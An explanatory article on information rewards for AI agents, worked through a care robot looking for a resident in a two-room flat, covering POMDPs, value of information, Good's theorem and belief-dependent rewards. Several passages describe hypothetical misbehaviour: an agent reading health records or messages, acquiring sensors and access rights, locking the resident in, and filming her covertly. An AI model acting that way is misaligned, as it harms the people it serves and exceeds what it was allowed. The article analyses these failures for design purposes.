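# When rewarding AI agents for gathering information leads to unwanted behaviour

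## Agents that are paid, openly or not, to know more

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers usually express the goal as a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and tries to maximise over time, either by planning ahead or by learning from trial and error (reinforcement learning). Hardly any agents can observe everything their reward depends on, so most have to gather information. Sometimes designers reward the agent directly for reducing its uncertainty. More often they reward only the task, and the agent gathers information because that helps it do the task better. Researchers describe such systems as being paid, knowing things and holding beliefs. These words are shorthand for numbers in a program, and using them doesn't imply any view about what, if anything, goes on inside the system.

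### The two-room flat

A care robot in the hall of a flat has to remind the resident to take her medicine. She is behind a closed door, in either the bedroom or the kitchen. The robot earns 10 points for entering the right room. If it enters the wrong one, it earns nothing and the attempt ends. Before choosing, it may listen at the bedroom door, losing 1 point each time. It hears a sound there 80% of the time if she is in the bedroom, and 20% of the time if she is in the kitchen, because of noise from the pipes and the neighbour's television.

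In *MLLM-Search*, Fung, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe existing robots with errands like this. Some search care homes for residents to remind them of meals and appointments, and others look for an elderly person at home.

The state is the room the resident is actually in, and the observation is the sound or the silence. Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, starting at one half for each room. The robot updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by the chance of the observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one sound, the bedroom gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the kitchen gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

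People also move. If the resident changes rooms with a probability of 10% in any minute, a belief of 0.8 that they are in the bedroom falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 after one minute, before the robot hears anything new. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) likewise splits belief tracking into a prediction step, which accounts for how the world may have changed, and an update step, which accounts for new sensor readings.

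Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty as a single number. For a belief b, the entropy in bits is H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), summed over the states s. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for certainty.

| What has happened | Belief in the bedroom | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One sound | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| One sound, then a minute in which she may have moved | 0.74 | 0.83 |
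| Two sounds, with no chance to move | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| One sound, then silence, with no chance to move | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that an observation can leave the robot less sure than before, although on average, over everything it might hear, listening never raises the entropy. Entropy also measures only how sure the robot is, so if both sounds came from the pipes, the robot is wrong even though its entropy has fallen to 0.32 bits.

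### Planning on a belief

The standard model of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) builds it from six parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, the observations, and the probability of each observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted a little. If the agent's model of the world is correct, its current belief contains all the useful information from the past, so a complete plan (a policy) can be a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

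A POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly every action does both. Stopping to ask the way delays a robot, and driving into a dead end teaches it something about the corridor. Their best-known example shows how much information an agent will gather without being told to. The agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. Listening deducts 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average, so it is better to listen first. Over a long run of such choices, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has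 to be five.

That reward function has no term for knowledge. The incentive to gather information is implicit, because the designers reward only the task and an agent that has found something out earns more reward from it. The same is true of the care robot. It finds the resident half the time if it goes straight in, and four times in five if it listens once and acts on the result. Listening is worth the one-point penalty if the value of information (how much better an agent expects to do at its task if it can learn something before acting) is greater than that penalty. The robot has no reason to go on listening once another sound could not improve its choice of door enough to make up for losing another point. But an implicit incentive takes account only of the penalties that the designer specified, such as the point for listening. If there is a camera in the bedroom and the designer has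 set no penalty for using it, the best policy uses it.

An explicit information reward is a term in the reward function. Lauri and colleagues subtract the agent's uncertainty, multiplied by a weight, from the ordinary task reward. With a weight of 3 and entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the care robot would lose 3 points for each minute it was completely uncertain, about 2.2 for each minute at a belief of 0.8, and none once it was certain. Other versions reward the fall in entropy that an observation causes, or the whole change in certainty from one step to the next, and these lead to different behaviour.

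Small differences in what earns the reward can change an agent's behaviour even in a two-room flat. *From Reactive to Active Sensing* (Veiga and Renoux, 2023) surveys 51 papers in which information is the goal, not just a means to one. In many of them, the robot is rewarded for being where the target is or for having it in view, so it gets no credit for locating the target by elimination. If such a robot finds the kitchen empty, it can infer that the resident is in the bedroom. It still has to go there to earn the reward, whereas a robot rewarded for certainty could stop at the kitchen door.

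*Proactive Intention Recognition for Joint Human-Robot Search and Rescue Missions* (2019) describes a robot that searches alongside a human rescuer, whose presence is informative. One variant of the robot earns 0.1 points whenever it observes the rescuer. This bonus can keep the robot trailing the slower human when it already knows where the target is. Rewarding information gain instead avoids this problem but requires more computation.

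### Why designers pay for information at all

The best policy in a POMDP already gathers the information it needs, so a perfect planner needs no extra reward for doing so. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) compares this policy with a naive one that plans as if no future observation would change its belief. Adding expected information gain to the naive planner's reward brings its policy closer to the best one, because the bonus compensates for the planner's failure to account for what it will learn. Wei notes that the same bonus can distract an agent from the rewards of the task.

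Real planners lack foresight because they have limited time to think. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, studies problems where an agent must gather information long before it can use it. A popular planning method that simulates possible futures tends to skip the information-gathering action because it does not bring the agent closer to the goal. Pokharel adds entropy to the rule that picks which action to simulate next, and the altered planner did significantly better on a test problem set in a hallway.

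Learning agents have a different problem. A robot that is rewarded only at the end of a long task may never reach the end by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. The usual solution is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the common formula, in which the total reward at each step is the reward from the environment plus the intrinsic reward multiplied by a weight, β. Some intrinsic rewards are given for surprise, measured by errors in the agent's own predictions, and others for reaching new situations. Such an agent often needs to learn how its world works, such as which doors open or what the lift does, whereas the care robot only needs to find out which of two known states it is in.

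Adding a bonus changes the reward function, and so changes the problem the agent is solving. For this reason, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the bonus should fade to zero once the agent has understood its surroundings. Most methods fix the bonus's weight, β, by hand, and *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a bad choice can leave the agent worse at its task than having no bonus. Maximising a bonus also doesn't always lead to good exploration. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) judge exploration by how well an agent's history can substitute for the experience it would have had if it had acted differently. They construct one simple environment in which an agent can maximise any of several standard intrinsic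 rewards, including one for information gain, and still explore less well than another policy would.

Language models are now rewarded for gathering information too. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked something important, yet models asked about the gap in fewer than 11% of those cases. Because a reward at the end of a conversation does not show which questions were worth asking, they scored each question during training. The score combined the number of missing details the question drew from a simulated user, up to a cap, with an estimate of how good the eventual answer would be, minus a deduction for long dialogues. The trained model drew out missing information on over 88% of vague requests and did not pester people whose requests were complete. Zhang and colleagues had made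 the vague requests by deleting details from complete ones, so they had a list of exactly what was missing. A nosy question about anything else earned no credit and wasted a turn. This is a fairly safe way to reward information gathering, but it requires a list of the missing details. Developers of agents that search for answers over many steps have the same complaint about end-of-task rewards. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that score the intermediate steps by the information they bring.

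Finally, some jobs consist mostly of gathering information. Lauri and colleagues list environmental monitoring, search and rescue, and surveillance. The skill involved is usually called active sensing, in which the agent decides what to observe, when, where and how. Veiga and Renoux add that this includes deciding when an observation is not worth the effort.

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty about a person by starting with a better belief instead of looking. Chung, Farhan and colleagues (2026), in *CSIR*, built a delivery robot that forms its belief from the wording of the request, and trusts a hint less when the speaker sounds unsure. If a daughter says that her mother might be in the bedroom, and the robot reads this as a 90% chance but trusts it only halfway, it averages 90% with the 50% it would assume without the hint, and starts at 70%. Chung and colleagues chose this approach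 because earlier methods relied on activity logs and daily schedules, which are often unavailable for privacy reasons. The robot of Fung and colleagues can draw on a database that may include visitor logs and electronic health records. These would surely help it find people, but the distance it saves on the way to a resident is irrelevant to whether a robot delivering a reminder ought to read them.

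### When the payment goes wrong

A robot can have a reason to read health records even if nobody tells it to. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which are pursued for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are pursued because they serve something else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the idea that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning useful for such a wide range of final goals that one could expect an agent to have them without knowing its final goals. Information and resources are usually listed as examples. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea, at least as it applies to power, but doubts how much it predicts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the strongest version, in which pursuing such goals would end in the permanent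 disempowerment of humanity. The care robot can cause trouble even if none of these claims about convergence is true.

When designers reward only the task, they reward information gathering implicitly, and the agent has no use for more information once it no longer helps with the task. An explicit reward makes gathering information one of the agent's goals. Cameras, passwords and battery charge then become useful for reaching that goal, and unless someone has arranged for the reward to stop, it continues after the resident has taken her medicine.

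Rewarding an agent for gathering information can lead to four main forms of unwanted behaviour. The first is intrusive sensing, which is observation that burdens the person observed or breaks an expectation she is entitled to have, as when the robot opens the bedroom door every minute to check whether the resident is there. Second, an agent may take private data, such as the resident's messages, because they would help it predict where she will be. Third, it may gather resources that the job does not require, such as extra sensors, computing power or access rights, because each brings in more information. Fourth, it may control what there is to observe, for example by locking the resident in the bedroom so that it can be quite sure where she is.

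## What a piece of information is worth

Suppose that at this hour the resident is in the bedroom with probability 0.7 and in the kitchen with probability 0.3. The care robot has to bring her the medicine, again with 10 points for the right room and only one attempt. If it acts without finding out more, it should go to the bedroom, which earns 7 points on average. If it knew where she was, it would earn 10. Knowing her location for certain is therefore worth 3 points, and no sensor can be worth more than that for this errand.

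The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) credits this definition to Ronald Howard and to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. Howard priced information this way in "Information Value Theory" (1966), using the example of a construction company that is about to submit a sealed bid and has to decide how much to pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid.

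In symbols, let u(a, s) be the reward for action a in state s. An agent with belief b that acts at once can expect, at best,

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s).

If it first makes an observation, and observation o would change its belief to bₒ, then

value of information = Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ) − V(b).

A perfect observation reveals the state itself, so

value of perfect information = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − V(b).

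An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each possible observation, instead of having to pick one action for all of them.

### Bits that change nothing

The robot might have a camera that identifies the right room 90% of the time, or a microphone that does so 60% of the time.

| Sensor | Average fall in entropy, in bits | Expected reward | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
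| None | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Microphone, 60% accurate | 0.024 | 7 | 0 |
| Camera, 90% accurate | 0.456 | 9 | 2 |
| Perfect sensor | 0.881 | 10 | 3 |

If the camera indicates the kitchen, the robot's belief that the resident is there rises from 0.30 to 0.79, so it goes there. It also follows the camera when the reading is the bedroom, so it finds the resident nine times in ten and earns 9 points on average. If the microphone indicates the kitchen, the belief rises only to 0.39, and the resident is still more likely to be in the bedroom. No microphone reading can change what the robot does, so the microphone is worth nothing. So is any sensor here that is less than 70% accurate. Yet the microphone reduces uncertainty, so the robot would receive a gain reward for using it.

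Several readings can be valuable together even if one alone is worth nothing. Suppose the robot can listen three times, with independent errors. If all three readings point to the kitchen, its belief in the kitchen reaches 0.59 and it changes its decision. The three readings together are worth 0.2 points, although any one or two of them would be worth nothing. A planner that considers only the next reading would therefore never start listening, which is a simple example of the weakness Pokharel found when information becomes useful only later. This also makes it harder to argue that a robot has no use for a piece of personal data, because an item that would change nothing by itself might change something in combination with others.

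### Why free information should not hurt

None of the values in the table is negative. This follows from a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that a rational agent expects to do at least as well by looking before it acts as by acting without looking, provided that looking uses up no resources. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the evidence to one based on part of it, if each correctly reflects the evidence it uses.

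The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. For each pair of an action and a reading, multiply the reward by the probability of earning it with that reading. With the camera, these are the contributions to the robot's expected reward:

| | Camera points to bedroom | Camera points to kitchen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the bedroom | 6.3 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3 |

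Without the camera, the robot must choose a single row, and the better row gives 7. With it, the robot can choose the larger number in each column, for a total of 6.3 + 2.7 = 9. Picking the best entry in each column never gives less than the best single row, and it gives the same only if one action is best whatever the reading, as with the microphone. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that lets each state have the tax regime that suits it best, which makes total income at least as high as under any uniform regime.

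Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage had independently proved the theorem in 1954. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931.

Good also applied the argument to evidence an agent already has. Consulting a record is itself an observation, so if it takes practically no time or effort, the agent does best to keep reading until it has exhausted the record. For philosophers, this settled Ayer's question. It also means that a care-home robot that can read visitor logs and health records this easily never has a reason of its own to skip a page that might improve its choice of room.

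Ahmed and Salow list most of the proof's assumptions. Looking must be free and must not affect anything on which the success of the available actions depends. The agent must maximise expected utility (for the robot, expected reward), update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and be sure in advance that it will still do both after looking. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, adds that the agent's preferences must stay the same. The observation must also tell the agent exactly which of a set of mutually exclusive outcomes has occurred.

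### Comparing sensors without knowing the task

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking. The American statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he calls one experiment more informative than a second if, whatever the decision, a decision-maker can achieve with the first any expected losses achievable with the second. An experiment here is any source of observations whose probabilities depend on the state, such as a camera.

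One sensor is a garbling of another if adding random noise to the other's output can reproduce its output. Reversing the camera's reading at random 37.5% of the time gives a sensor that is right 60% of the time, like the microphone. A robot with the camera could therefore always imitate a robot with the microphone, so the camera is at least as good for any task and any starting belief about the two rooms. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, which is harder to prove: if one sensor is at least as good as another for every task, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

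Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some task. Measuring their information in bits doesn't show which is better for a given task. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three states, which fits the flat if the resident may also be out. Suppose she is out with probability 3/8, in the kitchen with probability 3/8 and in the bedroom with probability 1/4. The robot earns 10 points for visiting the room she is in, and nothing if she is out. Without a sensor, it should try the kitchen, which earns 3.75 points on average.

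A bedroom sensor always triggers when the resident is in the bedroom, and gives a false alarm a third of the time when she isn't. It lowers entropy by 0.31 bits on average. The robot goes to the bedroom if the sensor triggers and to the kitchen if it doesn't, and earns 5 points on average. A front door sensor always signals "out" when she is out, never when she is in the bedroom, and a third of the time when she is in the kitchen. It lowers entropy by 0.66 bits on average, more than twice as much, but the robot still earns only 3.75 points. The robot learns much more about whether the resident is out, but this doesn't help it deliver her medicine. An agent with a gain reward would choose the door sensor.

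Ranking one signal above another in Blackwell's ordering requires much more than a larger fall in entropy. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, due to Morris DeGroot. The better signal must lower expected uncertainty at least as much as the other on every concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy.

According to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), Blackwell's guarantee holds only for losses that do not depend on the data, so the ordering leaves out any harm done in collecting them. The guarantee also assumes that whoever uses the data makes the best possible decision at every belief. If they use a cruder rule, better data can lead them to beliefs for which the rule gives the wrong decision. For example, a robot that always acted on its latest reading would earn 6 points with the microphone,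 one fewer than with no sensor.

### Where the guarantee fails

The simplest failure occurs when looking uses up resources. Suppose each look through the camera uses battery charge and time worth 1.5 points. The first look is worth taking because it is worth 2, but a second is not. After a reading of "bedroom", a second look would be worth nothing by itself, since even a contrary reading would only return the belief to 0.7. After a reading of "kitchen", it would be worth about 1.1, which is still less than 1.5. The robot can use the same calculation to work out what an extra sensor would be worth. Thinking can also use more resources than it is worth. Wheeler quotes Savage's example of a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π, who in theory ought to calculate the digit even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

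People may react to being watched. Caine, Šabanović and Carter's *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* reports an experiment in which older adults took steps to protect their privacy around monitoring technologies, including a camera and a stationary robot. Suppose the resident covers the lens when the camera comes on, and spends half her time in the kitchen to avoid it. The robot gets no usable reading and now finds her half the time, so it earns 5 points on average instead of 7. Looking lowered its score by 2 points, even though the camera used no battery and the robot reasoned correctly afterwards. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because looking changed where she was likely to be. A robot that modelled her reaction would leave the camera off.

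Knowing something can also be a disadvantage when others know that you know it. Wheeler describes Martin Osborne's game with two players and two equally likely states of the world. The first player has a safe option and two risky ones, each best in one of the states. If neither player knows the state, she takes the safe option, the other player cooperates, and both earn 2. If she learns the state and the other player knows this, he can predict that she will take the risky option that suits it. His best reply then leaves her with at most 1.5, so she would do better to refuse the information, even if it were free. Something similar could happen in the flat if the resident lets in a robot that knows little about her but locks out one that she knows has been reading her messages.

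Wheeler argues that an agent whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities can have reason to avoid information even when it acts alone and the information has no hidden downside. This can happen even though, in Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation". Suppose an agent thinks that the chance of Germany winning the next World Cup is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. It can bet that Germany's result will match a fair coin, with heads counting as a win, gaining €1 if it is right and losing €1 if it is wrong, or it can pay €0.50 to avoid the bet. Before the coin lands, the chance of a match is exactly one half, so the bet is worth €0 and the agent takes it. Once it has seen the coin, whichever way it fell, the chance of a match is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that judges each option by its worst case now values the bet at −€0.80 and pays the €0.50. It can foresee this,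 so it would rather not see the coin. Designers who make an agent cautious by having it plan for the worst case can therefore also give it a reason to avoid information.

Ahmed and Salow challenge a different assumption, that the agent can tell exactly what it has observed. They imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions. The viewer can tell where it points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, it could be at 52, 53 or 54 as far as the viewer can tell. Two of these are even, so the viewer pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. If the hand is at an even number, two of the three possibilities are odd, so the viewer bets on odd and also loses. The example requires that the viewer can't say which three positions the glance left open, because anyone who could would know that the hand was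 at the middle one. Some philosophers deny that anyone could be in that situation. A robot that stores its readings as exact numbers would usually avoid the problem.

In practice, the most serious weakness of Good's theorem seems to be that the agent's beliefs can be mistaken. The theorem concerns what the agent expects to gain, by its own probabilities. Hosiasson's two arguments of 1931, as Torsell reconstructs them, show how this differs from what the agent actually gains. The first concludes that a better-informed bettor really does gain at least as much over a series of bets, but it assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Without that assumption, the second concludes only that the bettor expects to gain. If the robot believes that a 60% accurate camera is 90% accurate, it calculates that looking is worth 2 points. It then follows every reading and earns 6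 points on average instead of the 7 it would have earned without looking.

*2-Step Agent* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulations of a decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule to learn from the predictions of a medical AI model. If the decision-maker starts with a badly mistaken belief, the predictions can make them more certain of a wrong estimate of how well a treatment works. The wrong estimate harms patients only when it falls below the threshold for giving the treatment, because only then does it change what the decision-maker does.

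### Costs that fall on the person observed

Now suppose that every assumption holds, so the camera works, using it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, and the resident doesn't notice. She still loses privacy by being filmed in her bedroom, which is as bad for her as losing 4 points. With the camera on, the robot earns 9 points and she loses 4, for a total of 5, compared with 7 when it is off. The robot turns the camera on anyway, because its reward is 9 with the camera on and 7 with it off, and doesn't include her loss.

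Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than the person or firm whose decision causes it, as with pollution. The camera's cost to the resident is external in this sense, even though the robot is there to help the resident. Good's theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that free information will not leave the agent worse off by its own measure.

Her reactions may not protect her either. If she sees the camera and avoids it, the robot loses 2 points by looking, so it has a reason to stop. If the camera is hidden, she cannot react, and the robot gains 2 points. An agent that loses points for intrusion only when the people it watches react has an incentive to watch them without their knowledge.

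The obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for the resident's loss of privacy. Any penalty above 2 points would keep the camera off. The designer can sometimes rule out a sensor without knowing its details. Perfect information is worth only 3 points here, so no sensor that causes the resident a 4-point loss can be justified for this errand. A diagram of what influences what can sometimes show, without any numbers, that an observation would be worthless. But a penalty that is right for one task may be wrong for another. If the medicine were urgent and worth 30 points, the camera would be worth 6, more than the 4-point loss, and by this calculation leaving it off would be the worse choice. The resident could reasonably reject the calculation's assumptions that privacy and medicine can be measured on one scale and that someone else may make the trade for her.

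The size of the penalty also depends on whom the designer asks about the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AgeTech Sector Report* (2026) finds that caregivers are consistently more positive about technology for older people than older people themselves are. The gap is widest for tools with monitoring features such as cameras, which caregivers see as relieving some of their burden but older people experience as surveillance. A penalty based on the daughter's opinion would probably be too low.

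Sometimes the robot can get the benefit of information without having it. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's principle with the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Learning the answer is one way to do this, but a mechanism that responds to the answer works just as well, even if the agent never learns it. In the flat, a speaker in each room could play the reminder when someone enters, and keep no record. The resident would hear it wherever she was, and the robot would learn nothing about where that was. With a dispenser that she goes to herself, the robot would not need to reach her at all. FPF found that a single-purpose medication dispenser was the most accepted of the products it compared, well ahead of an AI companion with a camera on nearly every measure.

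## Rewards written on the agent's beliefs

The care robot values a look at the resident only while it has a decision to make. A designer may want the robot to know which room she is in all day, even when it has no medicine to deliver, in case a nurse calls to ask. The obvious way to achieve this is to reward the robot for being certain of her location, which an ordinary POMDP reward cannot do.

### Why an ordinary reward cannot pay for certainty

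An ordinary reward r(s, a) depends on the true state s and the action a. The agent cannot see the state, so it plans with the expected reward at its belief b:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a).

This is linear in the belief, so in the flat its graph against the probability that the resident is in the bedroom is a straight line. If the designer wants to give 1 point for certainty, whichever room the resident is in, the line must be at 1 at both ends. It is then also at 1 in the middle, so the robot gets the same point when it has no idea where she is.

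The highest total reward an agent can expect need not vary linearly with its beliefs, because the agent can choose different actions at different beliefs. But certainty is then valuable only when a choice depends on it, as it did when the robot was delivering the medicine.

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), removed the restriction. Their model, the ρ-POMDP (ρ is the Greek letter rho), keeps the states, actions, observations and probabilities of an ordinary POMDP but lets the reward be any function of the belief and the action. One of their examples is

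ρ(b) = log₂ n − H(b),

where n is the number of states. In the flat, this pays 1 for certainty and 0 for a 50/50 belief. Dropping the constant log₂ n leaves minus the entropy, and makes no difference to the best policy if the task lasts a fixed number of steps. If the robot can end the task itself, the constant matters a good deal. Minus entropy is never positive, so it gives the robot a reason to stop early, while the version with the constant is never negative and gives it a reason to carry on.

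Araya-López and colleagues argue that such a reward can be needed because designers sometimes separate finding information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what will turn up or how to respond. They are answering the objection that information is always a means to something, so a properly specified problem would never need to reward it. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, noting that somebody does use the information, but often a human whom the model leaves out.

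A reward based only on the agent's beliefs doesn't specify when the user knows enough. In *Evaluating POMDP Rewards for Active Perception* (2012), Eck and Soh note that such a reward therefore needs a separate stopping rule, and that it ignores the resources sensing uses. They compared belief rewards with task rewards in a simulated mine, where drilling for the right mineral earned 100 points, drilling for the wrong one lost 500, and each use of a sensor lost 2 or 5. When the agents planned further ahead, those with belief rewards earned less from the task than those with task rewards. A weighted mixture of the two rewards did best, although Eck and Soh warn that the weight is hard to choose in advance.

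### Convex rewards, and rewards that level off

Most work on ρ-POMDPs uses convex rewards. A reward is convex if its value at a mixture of two beliefs is never higher than the same mixture of its values at each. Negative entropy is convex. For example, a 50/50 belief is an even mixture of "certainly the bedroom" and "certainly the kitchen", and it earns less than either of those beliefs. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex, the highest total reward the agent can expect is also convex, however many steps remain.

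Good's theorem extends to agents that care about knowledge itself. An observation moves the agent to one of several possible beliefs, and the average of these, weighted by their probability, is its current belief. If the reward is a convex function of the agent's belief, the agent therefore never expects to lose reward by making a free observation, as long as observing doesn't change the world.

A convex reward also cannot rise and then level off. Suppose the nurse needs only 90% confidence, so the designer increases the reward up to 90% and keeps it constant above that. This reward is not convex, because a convex reward that rises between 80% and 90% must rise at least as much between 90% and 100%.

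Researchers accepted this restriction because it made the problem solvable. Standard planners store the agent's expected total as the highest of a finite set of straight lines, or flat surfaces if there are more than two states. Entropy is curved, so no finite set reproduces it exactly. Araya-López and colleagues replace the curve with tangents, which touch it at chosen beliefs and lie below it elsewhere. In the flat, take tangents to minus entropy at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7. The second pays −0.51 if the resident is in the bedroom and −1.74 if she is in the kitchen. At a belief of 0.7, this averages

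0.7 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.74) = −0.88,

which is exactly minus the entropy. At 50/50 the approximation gives −1.13 instead of −1, and at certainty it gives −0.51 instead of 0. More tangents reduce the error. The proof that they do so reliably takes some care, because the slope of the entropy curve becomes infinite at certainty. Araya-López and colleagues show that the error in the agent's expected total is at most Cδ^α/(1 − γ). Here δ measures how far a belief can be from the nearest tangent point, γ is the discount factor, and C and α depend on the reward.

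Later work relaxes the convexity requirement. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its slope never exceeds some fixed limit. Given such a limit for the expected total reward, a planner can calculate the total at a few beliefs and bound it at all others. Fehr and colleagues (2018) found a limit for tasks with no fixed end, but only for discount factors below 0.5, where a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) extends the result to every discount factor below 1. The reward must itself be Lipschitz continuous, which excludes entropy but allows its straight-line approximations and the reward that levels off at 90%.

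The result also covers rewards for staying uncertain, which engineers use in privacy-preserving control. Molloy tested both kinds of reward on an agent moving around a three-by-three grid, whose only sensor showed whether its current cell was black or white. Over 100 steps, the agent's best guess about its column was right 98.8 times on average when it was rewarded for certainty, 83.8 times when it moved at random, and 37.2 times when it was rewarded for uncertainty. The sensor was perfectly accurate in all three cases, and only the agent's movements differed, so a reward written on beliefs can change an agent's physical behaviour considerably.

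Planners that simulate possible futures as they go do not need a convex reward either. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) adapts a popular method of this kind to ρ-POMDPs and proves that the adapted version converges.

### Paying for correct guesses

Another approach, the POMDP with information rewards (POMDP-IR), keeps the ordinary POMDP and adds guesses. Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020) describe it in *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, and three of them had introduced it in 2015. At each step the agent takes a normal action, such as moving or switching on a camera, and may also guess about a fact that the designer has chosen. A correct guess is rewarded and a wrong one is penalised, but the guess has no other effect. Because the reward for guessing depends on the true state, it is an ordinary reward that ordinary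 planners can handle.

The designer sets the two amounts by choosing a threshold β, the belief above which guessing should be worthwhile:

reward for a correct guess = (1 − β)/β × penalty for a wrong one.

With a threshold of β = 0.8, a correct guess might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 4. After one sound from the bedroom, the care robot's belief is 0.8 and the expected reward for a guess is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. After two sounds, the belief is 0.94 and the expected reward is about 0.7. The expected reward becomes positive above the threshold and keeps rising until the robot is certain, so the robot still has a reason to check again at 94%.

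Satsangi and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent when the belief reward is the highest of a finite set of straight lines. They convert such a ρ-POMDP into a POMDP-IR by creating one guess for each line. The reward for that guess in each state is the line's height where the agent is certain of that state. The tangents above become two guesses, "bedroom" and "kitchen", each with a reward of −0.51 if right and −1.74 if wrong. An agent that always makes the guess with the highest expected reward then has the same expected total reward in both models, at every belief. The conversion also works in reverse. The theorem doesn't cover exact entropy, because that would need infinitely many guesses.

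The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) calculate how closely this reward, shifted by a constant, approximates negative entropy. With n possible answers, the error is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). That is 0.31 nats for two rooms. For 100 possible positions it is 3.6 nats, when the entropy itself can't exceed 4.6, so the approximation becomes rather poor. The scheme's advantage is that a learning system doesn't have to calculate a belief. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues trained one neural network to choose sensors and another to predict the answer, using recordings labelled with the truth, and applied the method to tracking people in a shopping mall.

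Two differences between the models matter for safety even where the theorem holds. The first, a practical one, is where the designer starts. A designer who bases the reward on entropy usually starts with the whole state, so the robot earns points for finding out what the resident is doing if the state includes it. A designer using POMDP-IR starts with a list of questions for the robot to answer, and can ask only which room the resident is in. The robot may still look into other things if they help it answer.

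The other concerns mistaken beliefs. The theorem compares the total rewards that an agent expects according to its model. If the robot is sure of the wrong room, minus entropy gives it the highest possible reward, while POMDP-IR penalises its wrong guess. POMDP-IR is therefore a grounded reward, provided that someone checks the guesses against the truth. A robot that only plans from its own model, and never learns from the rewards it actually receives, would behave the same way under either reward.

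### Ten steps in the flat

Researchers use three easily confused forms of information reward. Here, "before" means the robot's belief at a step just before it looks, already adjusted for the chance that the resident has moved, and "after" means its belief once it has acted.

- The level reward is minus the entropy after acting.
- The gain reward is the entropy before minus the entropy after.
- The difference reward is the entropy after the previous step minus the entropy after this one.

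The difference reward includes any certainty the robot loses when the resident moves, but the gain reward leaves that loss out because it is measured only from after the loss.

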